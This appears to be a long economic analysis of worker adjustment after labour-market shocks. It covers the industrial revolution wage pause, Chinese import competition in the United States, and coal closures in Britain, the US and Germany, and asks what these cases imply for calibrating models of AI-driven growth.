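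In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860. This rise came at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 per cent to under 9 per cent.

Allen had anticipated some of this with a check in current prices, which does not depend on the choice of index and still showed labour's share falling from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. But his later estimates, which Crafts cites, put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. They are based on social tables, in which writers of the time listed families and incomes by class. A large fall in labour's share now looks doubtful, and without one the elasticity of 0.2 would need re-estimating. Scarce capital could still have held wages back, but the size of its effect is less certain than the good fit of Allen's model suggests.

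### Slow productivity, population and food

Crafts thinks the slow growth of output per worker is more puzzling than the slow growth of wages. In 1820, half a century after James Watt patented his steam engine, output per worker was only 16 per cent above its 1770 level, and real wages were 12 per cent above theirs. Slow wage growth needs less explaining if there was little growth to share. Steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places, and even in 1851 textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* (2021), Crafts also found a gradual acceleration with no sudden take-off.

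Faster population growth held back real wages. The population grew by 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent between 1770 and 1820, as people married younger and fewer died of smallpox and typhus. Crafts and Mills estimated how wages, births and deaths affected one another in England from 1570 to 1850. They found that before 1760 the population could grow by 0.4 per cent a year without lowering real wages. After 1760 the limit was 1.5 per cent, because technology was improving faster. When they removed the demographic shocks of the late eighteenth century from the model, real wages grew by 1.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840, compared with 0.15 per cent in their data. At the higher rate, wages would have roughly doubled over those sixty years instead of rising by 9 per cent.

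The published version, *Considering the Counterfactual* (2022), reaches the same conclusion. Crafts and Mills caution that their model leaves out any effect of population on invention. A larger market might have encouraged inventors, while cheap labour might have discouraged them. Their equation also links wages directly to the number of people, so it cannot show whether the extra workers were short of land, food or capital.

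Population growth may help explain the pause in wage growth. When Allen ran his model with no population growth, the pause disappeared because the economy no longer had to equip and house so many additional workers. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were keeping up with output, so population growth cannot have been the whole cause.

Other historians blame war and high food prices. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars pushed up food prices at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept them high until 1846. Allen suggests that these events were incidental, since his model reproduces the pause without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, because a model can fit the data while leaving out a real cause. In Crafts's figures, the gap between consumer prices and the prices of what workers produced more than accounts for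 the lag of pay behind output per worker from 1800 to 1830. The product wage, which is pay measured against the prices of what workers produced, grew by 0.59 per cent a year, faster than output per worker at 0.31 per cent, but pay measured against consumer prices grew by only 0.15 per cent. Food prices and cheaper exports both help explain the lag, although Crafts does not separate their effects.

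### Bargaining power and the direction of technology

In 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but in 1821 he published a chapter retracting that view. Acemoglu and Johnson think the distress of the handloom weavers probably changed his mind, and they use the episode to argue that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages.

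Acemoglu and Johnson's economic argument rests on the difference between average and marginal productivity. A new machine can raise output per worker while reducing what one additional worker would add, and demand for labour depends on what that additional worker would add. Wages can still rise if the cheaper product creates enough work in related tasks, as machine-spun yarn did for weavers, or if new technology gives people new tasks. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that such new tasks were rare before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. Crafts dates the change earlier, noting that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846.

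Acemoglu and Johnson add that workers may gain little from higher productivity if they have no power. Fewer than 10 per cent of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Mill owners in the same area agreed not to hire people who had quit one another's mills. Employment in cotton factories grew between 1806 and 1820, but factory workers' real wages fell by about 10 per cent.

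They also treat the direction of technology as a choice shaped by incentives and by who holds power. Early mill owners used machines to replace skilled men with women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. After 1850, railways, heavy industry and standardised parts created design, repair and clerical work, while wider voting rights and stronger unions helped workers claim a share of the gains.

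This account is hard to test against Allen's because capital had accumulated, new tasks had appeared and workers were gaining political power by the 1850s, all at about the same time. Acemoglu and Johnson do not estimate how much each contributed. Their evidence is strongest for cotton, where the findings hold with either Allen's or Clark's prices. Nationally, a loss of bargaining power should have reduced labour's share of income, but Crafts finds no lasting fall. The argument remains influential in the debate about AI. MIT's Stone Center (2026) restated it in May, with the weavers as the example of productivity growth that failed to help workers.

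### Why the wage lag is not a reallocation rate

An economist looking for a historical adjustment speed might be tempted to take one from the pause. On Allen's original figures, wages in 1840 were 23 per cent below where they would have been had they kept pace with output since 1780. By 1900 the shortfall was 10 per cent. A gap that shrinks from 23 to 10 per cent in sixty years is closing at

ln(23/10) / 60 = 1.4 per cent a year,

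which means a half-life of about 50 years. As a reallocation rate this would be extraordinarily low, below even the 2 per cent a year that Lehr and Restrepo assume for cohort replacement.

Allen's model, however, has a single labour market in which all workers earn the same wage and move between jobs instantly. It still produces a wage lag of about four decades, because saving out of profits takes that long to supply the capital that higher productivity requires. If an economist fitted a model in which workers change jobs slowly to the same wage data, the estimated reallocation rate would be far too low, because it would also reflect the effect of slow investment.

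Population growth, expensive food and falling export prices can also hold down real wages even when workers change jobs freely. Weak bargaining power can too, although the mill owners' agreement not to hire one another's workers would also have directly slowed movement between jobs.

In W. Arthur Lewis's 1954 model of development, surplus farm workers keep industrial wages low until factories have absorbed them all. The pace of absorption depends on how quickly capitalists build factories, so even this model does not rely on workers being slow to move. Allen doubts that the model fits Britain, because only 36 per cent of British workers were in agriculture in 1801, compared with 75 to 80 per cent in the countries Lewis had in mind.

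The pause is better suited to calibrating the elasticity of capital supply (how much the capital stock grows when the return to capital rises) than the speed of reallocation. In Allen's figures, the profit rate doubled from about 10 per cent to over 20 per cent before wages began to keep pace with output. Models of AI-driven growth need values for both parameters, and a single national wage series is not enough to estimate both.

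Pay gaps between places or trades are better evidence of how easily workers moved. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda found that farm wages rose in the North relative to the South between 1770 and 1860. If southern labourers could have moved north easily, migration should have limited the gap. Allen notes that one reason they stayed was that poor relief paid men to remain in the countryside. A regional gap is still an imperfect measure, because it also depends on how fast northern employers were adding jobs, but it at least compares workers who moved with workers who could have moved.

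## Chinese import competition in the United States

Between 1991 and 2007, annual US imports from China rose from $26 billion to $330 billion in 2007 prices. Over the same years, the share of working-age Americans with manufacturing jobs fell from 12.6 to 8.4 per cent. Many economists had expected this surge in imports, known as the China shock, to do only modest harm because workers would move to other industries and regions, spreading the losses thinly. Researchers can test this expectation by using social security and payroll records to follow the same people from job to job for up to two decades, which they can't do for the handloom weavers because no comparable records exist.

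### Measuring local exposure

The usual method comes from Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that share a local labour market. Nobody records which town loses business to an imported chair, so they shared out each industry's import growth according to where its American workers were:

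exposure of zone *i* = Σ (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ⱼ) × (Δ*M*ⱼ / *L*ᵢ).

*L*ᵢⱼ is the zone's employment in industry *j*, *L*ⱼ is national employment in that industry, Δ*M*ⱼ is the growth in US imports of that industry's goods from China, and *L*ᵢ is the zone's total employment. The sum runs over 397 manufacturing industries. For example, a zone with 10,000 workers might have 1,000 of the country's 20,000 furniture makers, or 5 per cent. If furniture imports from China rise by $200 million, the zone's share is $10 million, or $1,000 per worker.

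Exposure depends more on what a zone's factories make than on how many factories it has. By 2007 China supplied over 40 per cent of US imports of luggage and toys, so a toy-making town was far more exposed than a town with as many factory workers in an industry where China sold little. The main estimates hold the overall share of manufacturing constant and compare places with different kinds of factories.

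A simple comparison would understate the harm, because imports and American furniture jobs can rise together when Americans buy more furniture. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts US imports from China but should be unrelated to American demand. They chose the growth of China's exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. More productive Chinese factories would raise sales in all of these countries, whereas an American furniture boom would not. With the instrument, each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade is estimated to lower manufacturing employment by 0.60 per cent of the working-age population, compared with 0.17 per cent without it.

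The instrument would give a biased estimate if another shock had hit the same industries in every rich country. Automation, for example, could have weakened labour-intensive manufacturing everywhere and so increased imports from China. Autor and colleagues cannot rule this out, but two checks count against it. The zones that later faced the most Chinese competition were not losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s. The estimate also barely changes when they control for the share of local jobs in routine work, which computers could most easily take over.

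Between 2000 and 2007, a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports lost 4.5 per cent more of its manufacturing jobs than one at the 25th. The more exposed zone's employment rate also fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and its average weekly earnings by an extra 0.8 per cent. Its population did not change significantly. Some people left the labour force permanently. Federal disability payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from the programme for workers displaced by trade.

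### Why local losses do not give a national total

These estimates measure differences between places, so they miss any effect that reaches every place equally. If imports destroy 3 per cent of jobs in exposed towns and 1 per cent elsewhere, the comparison shows a gap of 2 percentage points. It shows the same gap if exposed towns lose 1 per cent of their jobs while other towns gain 1 per cent, perhaps because cheap goods leave people with more to spend. The country has lost jobs in the first case, but in the second it has lost none if the two groups of towns started with the same number of jobs.

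To get a national figure, Autor and colleagues multiplied their local estimate by the average growth in exposure, which implied that rising imports would explain 44 per cent of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population between 1990 and 2007. They then counted only the 48 per cent of the variation in import growth that they attributed to changes in China, which cut the figure to 21 per cent, or 1.53 million jobs. The calculation assumes that imports reduced the total number of manufacturing jobs rather than just relocating them. They defended this assumption by noting that China sold the United States far more than it bought.

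*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021), a follow-up paper, put the shock's share of the national decline at 55 per cent for 2000 to 2019. Bertrand (2021), commenting on that paper, questioned how much of the decline the shock could explain, but accepted that it may have severely harmed some communities for a long time. The local damage is much better established than the national share, which is the least certain number in this research.

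### What happened to the workers

*The China Syndrome* compares places at different dates, so it cannot track individuals who moved or changed jobs. In *Trade Adjustment*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014) used social security records for about 508,000 people who worked steadily from 1988 to 1991, a fifth of them in manufacturing. They classified each person by their 1991 industry and tracked their earnings until 2007.

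Over those sixteen years, a manufacturing worker at the 75th percentile of industry exposure earned less than a similar worker at the 25th percentile by a total of 46 per cent of one year's starting pay, or an average of just under 3 per cent of starting pay a year. Multiplying the paper's estimates by the gap in exposure between the two workers shows where those losses occurred.

| Where the more exposed worker earned more or less | Earnings, as % of one year's starting pay | Time in work |
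|---|---|---|
| Original employer | −61 | −22 weeks |
| Other employers in the same industry | −20 | −7 weeks |
| Other manufacturing industries | +40 | +16 weeks |
| Outside manufacturing | −15 | +5 weeks |
| Industry not recorded (mostly new firms) | +11 | +6 weeks |
| *Total* | *−46* | *−2 weeks* |

(The earnings column does not sum exactly because of rounding, and the figures for work outside manufacturing are imprecise.)

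Workers exposed to Chinese import competition made up for nearly all their lost work time elsewhere, but only part of their lost pay. Judged only by how many people were back in work, the adjustment would have looked almost complete. The figures for time worked overstate the recovery, because the records count any year with some earnings as a year in work and so miss shorter spells of unemployment.

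Pay stayed low partly because many workers moved to another industry exposed to Chinese competition. In 2007, the correlation between the exposure of workers' original and current industries was 0.43. It would have been 0.17 if everyone who left their first employer had moved to an unexposed industry. Low-wage workers were especially likely to move from one exposed factory to another, and they lost the most. High-wage workers changed employers with little loss and more often left manufacturing.

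The losses grew throughout the period, and faster after 2001, when China joined the World Trade Organization. They therefore reflect both slow recovery from old shocks and the arrival of new ones, which makes them harder to convert into an annual rate, such as the 1.8 per cent that Lehr and Restrepo infer. The comparison also leaves out any fall in pay that affected all factory workers alike, so the true loss could be larger.

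### What happened to the places

Import competition levelled off in 2010, but according to *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, exposed zones still had fewer manufacturing jobs, lower employment rates and lower income per head in 2019. Autor and colleagues estimate that 86 per cent of the net loss of manufacturing jobs turned into a lower overall employment rate. American coal regions show a similar pattern, though the size of the effects differs.

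*Places versus People*, the 2025 study with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, seems to contradict this, since it found that jobs in exposed zones had more than recovered. The table gives its estimates for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last row is the change in the share of current working-age residents with jobs.

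| Effect of exposure | 2000 to 2010 | 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Exposed zones added jobs, but their working-age population grew faster, so a smaller share of residents had work. By 2019 that population was 3 to 5 per cent larger than it would have been without the import competition.

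The employment-rate gap shrank from 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points in nine years, a recovery of roughly 4 per cent a year. At that rate, half the gap would close in around 18 years. This estimate is weak because the 2019 gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It also describes whoever lived in these zones at each date, including many people who had never worked in the lost factories.

### Who filled the new jobs

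More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels. Most were low-paid, with 62 per cent of the net growth in the bottom third of the earnings range. Women accounted for nearly three-quarters of the net gain. Employment rose among US-born Hispanics and among college-educated immigrants, who were mostly Asian, and fell among US-born white and Black workers without degrees.

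In a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, people who were under 18 in 2000 added 1.7 points to employment, and adults with no recorded job in 2000, many of them immigrants, added 1.0 point. Former factory workers who stayed in the area and changed sector filled less than 6 per cent of the additional jobs outside manufacturing.

More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people not entering the sector, and only 14 per cent came from workers switching to other local sectors. English bootmaking shrank in much the same way, but few established workers there lost their jobs.

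Autor and colleagues also followed people who held manufacturing jobs in 2000. By 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure had reduced their employment rate by nearly a percentage point, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. In 2019, they were 2.5 percentage points more likely to work outside manufacturing in the same commuting zone, but often in industries that pay similar workers less. Workers who began in the bottom or middle third of earners were less likely to reach the top third, while those who began in the top third had nearly caught up.

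They were also 1.6 points less likely to be working in another zone. White workers drove the fall in migration, while Black, Hispanic and other workers moved more. Autor and colleagues suggest several reasons workers may have stayed, including family ties, lack of money, cheaper housing after the shock and similar job losses in the places they might have gone to, but their data do not show which mattered most. Ageing residents may have helped the local recovery, since Social Security and Medicare bring in money that pays for health care jobs.

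### Models that infer the cost of moving

Economists need a model to estimate whether the country as a whole gained, because local comparisons leave out some effects. In one group of trade models, economists infer the cost of changing jobs from how often people do it. Artuç, Chaudhuri and McLaren developed this approach in 2010 using data on moves between US industries, and found large costs.

In these models each worker compares the expected lifetime gain from moving, *G*, with the average cost of moving, *C*. Personal circumstances also matter, such as a partner's job or a bad manager, and *ν* measures how widely they vary. Under the usual assumption about how these circumstances are distributed,

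ln(movers / stayers) = (*G* − *C*) / *ν*.

If few more people move when pay elsewhere rises, personal circumstances must matter more than pay in decisions to move, so *ν* is large. Suppose *ν* is worth two years' pay, and 3 per cent of workers move each year to an industry no better than their own. Since ln(3/97) is about −3.5, *C* must be about seven years' pay. If the other industry then improves by the equivalent of half a year's pay, the share who move each year rises only from 3 to 3.8 per cent.

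The average cost of moving to a new job, seven years' pay, is so high because it includes workers who would never consider moving. Those who do move are mostly people who find it easy or attractive at the time.

In *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019) applied this approach to more than a thousand US labour markets, each defined by a sector and a state. That makes over a million pairs of markets, too many to estimate a moving cost for each, so they modelled changes over time instead. If moving from an Ohio factory to an Ohio hospital costs the same this year as last year, the cost cancels out of the change, and the observed number of movers already reflects it. They then simulated the economy with and without China's productivity growth.

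In a model by Caliendo and colleagues, the China shock eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, or 16 per cent of the observed decline. *The China Syndrome* attributes 982,000 manufacturing job losses to the shock over the same years, or 26 per cent of the decline. Caliendo and colleagues also found that the United States gained overall from the shock.

### How a country can gain while workers adjust slowly

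Cheaper goods benefit every household immediately, whether or not anyone changes jobs. Suppose imports raise everyone's real income by 1 per cent by lowering prices, while 3 per cent of workers, who start with average incomes, lose 20 per cent of theirs. The losses equal 0.6 per cent of national income, so the country has a net gain of 0.4 per cent in the first year. That gain grows as displaced workers find better jobs, however long that takes.

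Slow movement of workers can still delay most of the gain. In an early version of the model (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro 2015, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*), the shock raised US welfare by 0.2 per cent in the short run and 6.7 per cent in the long run. The estimated job loss in that version was about a million, nearly twice the published figure. Because the results changed so much between versions, they are better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how large its effects are.

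These models base their moving costs largely on ordinary job changes, and they predict more migration out of exposed zones, but that migration fell. The results of *Places versus People* fit better with models that allow less migration and longer joblessness. Most trade models also leave out the young entrants and immigrants who did most to rebuild employment in exposed zones. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that the shock changed relative local incomes far more than standard trade models predict.

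These failures concern who loses and for how long, and do not overturn the national gain. In *An Econometric Framework for General Equilibrium Analysis of Trade Shocks* (2025), Ugolini and Verma try to combine the two methods by estimating how a shock spreads between regions through competition and purchases of inputs.

### Objections to the local estimates

Some of the lost factory jobs were replaced by service jobs elsewhere. *Places versus People* discusses work by Bloom and colleagues (2024), who found that about 40 per cent of the trade-induced shift out of manufacturing between 1997 and 2007 took place within firms that cut factory work in some regions and expanded services in others. In a comparison between regions, such a shift appears as a local job loss even if the firm's total employment is unchanged, which is a good reason to distrust national job losses calculated from local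 ones. Few of the factory workers, however, moved to the new service jobs, whether with the same firm or another.

Chinese imports also included parts and materials that cut costs for other American firms, which could in principle have expanded and hired the displaced workers. Cheaper inputs created many jobs in Japan, but the studies of the United States that Autor and colleagues review found no such gain. Industries that bought the kinds of goods China was selling neither added nor lost many jobs, and American suppliers to the industries competing with China lost jobs. The case that imports lowered consumer prices is stronger, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* estimates that real incomes fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones even after allowing generously for cheaper goods. Autor and colleagues do not dispute that the country as a whole benefited. Hanson said when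 the paper appeared that nothing in it challenged the idea that free trade raises GDP.

The 2008 recession makes the later studies harder to interpret than the earlier ones. *Trade Adjustment* stops in 2007, and *The China Syndrome* relies on surveys centred on that year, so the recession cannot explain most of the damage they found. It may partly explain why the damage lasted, because people who lose jobs in a recession suffer larger lasting losses, and exposed zones may have been less able to withstand one. But manufacturing losses in these zones kept growing between 2010 and 2019, while the national economy was recovering, and more than 90 per cent of them were in the third of manufacturing industries most exposed to China. The recession, which ended in 2009, does not easily explain that pattern.

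Other economists blame wages and exchange rates that failed to adjust. In the simple model behind *The China Syndrome*, imports shrink manufacturing only when trade is unbalanced, because balanced trade would create enough export jobs to offset the loss. China held its currency fixed against the dollar until 2005, and in the 2000s its trade and investment income exceeded its payments abroad by an average of 5 per cent of GDP. A cheaper dollar would have helped American exporters hire. Wages that fell faster could also have saved some jobs. The model of Caliendo and colleagues omits this friction because it assumes perfectly competitive labour markets, according to the lecture slides *International Trade and Macro* (2023).

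Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues (2020) built a version in which wages fall slowly and the shock causes temporary unemployment. It fits the factory workers fairly well, because their extra moves out of work in exposed zones peaked within a few years and had almost disappeared by 2019. It fits the zones themselves less well, because their employment rates seem to have stayed low for much longer. If rigid wages and a fixed currency did contribute, however, part of the slow recovery reflects a shortage of jobs, and a reallocation rate fitted to this episode would understate how fast workers could move in an economy with more openings.

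## Coal mine closures

British miners who lost their jobs could rarely move to another pit, because nearly the whole industry closed after the year-long strike of 1984–85. American factory workers displaced by Chinese imports, by contrast, could often find work in another branch of manufacturing. The British government began withdrawing coal subsidies in 1985, and a third of the mines shut within two years. By 1994 only 26 of more than 200 mines were still working. The industry had employed 237,000 people in 1980, and *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) puts the loss by 1994 at about 90 per cent of that workforce. That is an average continuous decline of 16 per cent a year, with a half-life of about four years. It was faster than the decline of handloom weaving, which shrank by 11 per cent a year between 1835 and 1845.

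### Where the lost jobs went

Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University studied the coalfields in 1996 by drawing up labour market accounts. A miner who loses his job must take another local job, commute to one elsewhere, move away, look for work or stop looking. If the working-age population would otherwise have stayed the same, the entries have to balance:

coal jobs lost = new local jobs + extra commuting + people moving away + rise in unemployment + rise in people outside the labour force.

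*The State of the Coalfields 2024* (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, 2024) reports that the main response to the closures was a surge in men leaving the labour force, rather than a rise in unemployment. Most of these men moved onto incapacity benefits, which support people whose health limits their ability to work. Rud and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Fieldhouse and Hollywood that found the same pattern among miners. Of those recorded as miners in 1981, only about 30 per cent had a job in 1991, and over half said they were permanently sick or had retired early.

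An invented example shows how moving laid-off men onto incapacity benefits keeps the unemployment rate down. A town has 1,000 men of working age, of whom 900 have jobs, 50 are looking for work and 50 are outside the labour force. The unemployment rate counts only people who are working or looking for work, so it is 50 out of 950, or 5.3 per cent. The pit then lays off 200 men. If they all look for work and find none, the rate rises to 26 per cent. If 50 of them find jobs in the next town and 150 go onto incapacity benefits, the rate rises only to 6.3 per cent, although the share of men in work has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent.

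The men on incapacity benefits are not necessarily the ones who lost their jobs. When work is scarce, employers can choose the fittest applicants, so a healthy former miner may take a job that would otherwise have gone to a neighbour with a bad back. Fothergill and colleagues describe how claims spread in this way from former miners to other men and later to women.

### The accounts forty years on

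Almost all the former miners have reached pension age, but the same kind of account still shows a shortage of work. The table covers the former coalfields of England, Scotland and Wales, home to 5.75 million people. The top half uses job and commuting estimates from Fothergill and colleagues, and the bottom half is calculated from their unemployment rate and population figures.

| Former coalfields, 2022–23 | People |
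|---|---|
| Jobs located in the coalfields | 2,240,000 |
| Net commuting to jobs elsewhere | 350,000 |
| *Residents in work* | *2,590,000* |
| Unemployed and looking for work | 100,000 |
| Outside the labour force, including students | 860,000 |
| *All residents aged 16 to 64* | *3,550,000* |

Official unemployment in the coalfields has fallen faster than the national rate since 2011 and is now slightly below it. The coalfields are still behind on every other measure in the next table.

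| 2023 | Former coalfields | Great Britain | South East England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official unemployment rate | 3.7% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Employment rate, excluding students | 77.4% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Outside the labour force, excluding students | 18.7% | 16.0% | 14.1% |
| On incapacity benefits | 11.3% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Estimated "real" unemployment (2022) | 7.3% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Another 90,000 coalfield residents would have to find work to bring the employment rate up to the national average, 10,000 more than in 2018. About 114,000 fewer residents would be claiming incapacity benefits if the claim rate matched the national one. Compared with South East England, the coalfields have a shortfall of 170,000 people in work and about 195,000 extra claimants. In both comparisons, there are enough extra claimants to account for the whole employment shortfall, though this doesn't prove that they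 could all work.

The "real" unemployment rate in the last row is an attempt to estimate how many incapacity claimants could work. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam compare each area's incapacity claims with those in parts of Britain at or near full employment, adjust for differences in underlying health, and treat the remaining excess as hidden unemployment. For the coalfields this gives roughly 260,000 unemployed people, compared with 100,000 in the official count. Most of the hidden unemployed are not looking for work. They have health problems or disabilities and have given up on finding a suitable job, but many would probably be working if they lived somewhere with more vacancies.

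The estimate of hidden unemployment depends on the adjustment for health, which is difficult to get right. In the coalfields of England and Wales, 7.1 per cent of residents report bad or very bad health, compared with 5.2 per cent across the two countries. If the adjustment misses some of that extra illness, the estimate is too high. But losing a job can also damage health, so the closures may have caused some of the genuine illness. The gap in the employment rate is the safer figure to use because it does not depend on these judgements.

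The coalfields gained 220,000 employee jobs between 2012 and 2022, more than the number lost from coal since the strike. A change in tax rules may account for 40,000 to 50,000 of these by turning self-employed people into employees. Warehousing, often on old colliery sites, supplied nearly 30 per cent of the growth. Over roughly the same decade, the number of working-age residents born abroad rose by 104,000 in the English and Welsh coalfields alone. Fothergill and colleagues think that many older and less fit residents avoided warehouse work, and that employers turned to young migrants instead. As in the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, many of the new jobs went to people who had never held the old ones.

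Britain's former coalfields still have only 57 employee jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with 75 nationally. This may be harmless in places close to a city, such as the Lothian coalfield near Edinburgh, because residents can commute. The South Wales valleys have only 46 jobs per 100 working-age residents, and commutes are longer. Nearly one in five working-age residents there claims an out-of-work benefit.

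### What happened to miners' earnings

Rud and colleagues used the New Earnings Survey to find out what happened to 2,152 individual miners, which local accounts cannot show. The survey samples 1 per cent of British employees on the payroll tax system and tracks them by National Insurance number, even if they change employer or move house. The miners were aged 25 to 55, worked full time, had been with the same employer for at least two years and left mining permanently between 1979 and 1995. The data cover the four years before each miner's job loss and the fifteen years after.

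Because the whole industry was closing, few miners kept their jobs long enough to serve as a comparison group. Rud and colleagues instead compared each miner with a matched manual worker in manufacturing, who had the same broad occupation and a similar age, county, working week and earnings history. They did not require these workers to stay employed afterwards, a requirement that would have made the miners' losses look larger.

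| Miners included | Loss in first year | Loss after 15 years | Total loss, in years of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those in work at the time | 40% | 20% | 3.9 |
| Those who earned something within four years | 80% | 10–20% | 4.0 |
| All, with zero earnings for anyone missing from the records | 90% | 30% | 6.0 |

(The totals give less weight to later years, using a discount rate of 5 per cent.)

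These losses are very large. Rud and colleagues compare them with those in an American study of mass layoffs by Davis and von Wachter, in which workers lost about 1.7 years of pay over twenty years. The last row probably overstates the loss of income, because it counts former miners who became self-employed as earning nothing, and none of the figures include redundancy pay or benefits. But the first row adds up to nearly four years' pay even though it leaves out everyone without a job.

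Displaced miners lost pay partly because they lost a wage premium. Workers who moved into mining before 1984 gained 5 to 10 per cent in pay, perhaps as compensation for the danger or because of a strong union. The premium leaves most of the initial 40 per cent fall unexplained. Skills that were useful only underground are a likely reason, but the data cannot separate them from other causes, such as reluctance to move. Miners who found work in manufacturing did no better or worse than those who went into services.

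Most of the obvious objections to the design imply that the true losses were larger than estimated. Some miners may have left by choice, for example, but losses were greater when Rud and colleagues counted only departures that coincided with a mine closure in the same county. Losses were also greater for underground miners, and when the researchers compared miners with metalworkers, who had similarly specialised skills and often worked in equally remote places.

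Lower pay explains 64 per cent of the total loss in the last row, and time without a job explains 36 per cent. The miners in the first row had all left coal for other work, yet their pay gap closed by only 5 per cent a year, taking about 14 years to halve. The earnings gap in the last row closes faster, at about 8 per cent a year, but part of that is due to retirements in the comparison group. The average miner was about 41 when he lost his job, and by the end of the period some of the older comparison workers had stopped earning too, which narrowed the gap without raising the miners' earnings.

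### The women who lost work

Mine closures also harmed some people who had never worked in a mine. Aragón, Rud and Toews (2018), in *Resource shocks, employment, and gender*, found that after a British mine closed, more men and fewer women worked in local manufacturing and services. Wages and population also fell, and the effects lasted more than twenty years. An earlier version, *Mining closure, gender and employment reallocations* (2015), found that men replaced women mainly in manufacturing, with a smaller effect in services.

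If a former miner takes a factory job that a woman would otherwise have held, the number of people in work does not change, but an economist who followed only the miners would count his move as a success. The rate at which displaced workers find new jobs can therefore overstate how fast a local economy adjusts, and their earnings losses can understate the total harm. Both problems get worse when there are few vacancies.

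### American coal regions

The US coal industry had two large contractions, one in the 1980s, when falling oil prices reduced demand for coal, and another in the 2010s, when power companies replaced it with natural gas and renewable energy. After the first, employment and earnings in coal counties fell steeply and more residents began claiming government support. In a 2002 study of the coal boom and bust, Dan Black, Kermit Daniel and Seth Sanders found that disability claims rose when local earnings fell. Black, Sanders and Terra McKinnish later found that losses in mining spread to local shops, builders and services, but hardly affected factories that sold to the rest of the country.

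The disability result supports the British account of hidden unemployment. Coal prices can change much faster than the health of a county's population, so if claims fall in a boom and rise in a bust, some claimants must be people who would work if the available jobs paid enough.

*Local Labor Market Impacts of the Energy Transition* (Hanson, 2023) followed coal regions from 1980 to 2019. Earnings and employment rates fell and stayed low. Income support rose only temporarily, but use of Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older, disabled and poor people, grew a great deal. The population eventually fell substantially, unlike in the areas exposed to Chinese imports. Younger workers were the most likely to leave, so the remaining residents were disproportionately old, sick and poor.

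In *Trapped or Transferred*, Hyun instead followed individual workers, using records of 1.35 million Americans who left jobs in fossil fuel extraction between 1999 and 2019. After a local fall in demand for fossil fuel workers, their earnings declined for about seven years and had only partly recovered after ten. Workers who stayed in the sector lost nearly twice as much as those who switched to another. Many of those who stayed were men in jobs specific to the industry, who may have had worse alternatives, so the difference doesn't show that switching would have halved their losses. Their experience resembles that of low-paid factory workers who moved from one industry exposed to Chinese imports to another.

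### Whether slower closure helped in Germany

Germany ran down its coal industry more slowly than Britain. *The Welfare Costs of Job Loss and Decarbonization* (Haywood, Janser and Koch, 2021) covers lignite, a soft brown coal dug from open pits and burned in nearby power stations. Employment in lignite mining fell from over 90,000 in 1992 to about 13,000 in 2017, a decline of 8 per cent a year, which was half the British rate. The government then planned to end coal power by 2038, with early retirement and job guarantees for the remaining workers.

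Haywood and colleagues studied the employment histories of nearly 147,000 people who had worked in the coal industry. They estimated that a coal worker would lose his job once in 37 years on average, compared with once in about seven years for the other jobs these people held. Those who did lose a coal job took an average of three and a half years to find work outside the industry, and their pay was 27 per cent lower.

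Haywood and colleagues used these rates in a model to compare the expected lifetime income of a worker who keeps a coal job with that of one who has just lost it. Both figures allow for future job losses, and the second includes unemployment benefits. The difference averages €155,000, or 5.8 years' pay. They then gave the displaced worker in the model some of the advantages of a coal job to see how much the difference would shrink.

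| What the new job offers | Cost of losing a coal job |
|---|---|
| Actual pay and job security | €155,283 |
| Same pay as coal | €128,240 |
| Same job security as coal | €64,800 |
| Same pay and job security as coal | €3,411 |

The initial spell of unemployment accounts for only €3,411, about 2 per cent of the total. The main cost is that a displaced coal worker enters a labour market in which he will probably lose his job again.

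The estimated loss from unemployment is almost certainly too low. A worker on average coal pay who spent a full year on benefits worth 60 per cent of his old wage would lose about €10,600 in that year alone. The model's estimate is smaller because its equations allow people to retire only from a job, so three years of unemployment postpone the rest of a career when they would really use up part of it. The finding that insecure and worse-paid work accounts for most of the cost is more believable, and it fits the British evidence that lower pay mattered more than time without a job.

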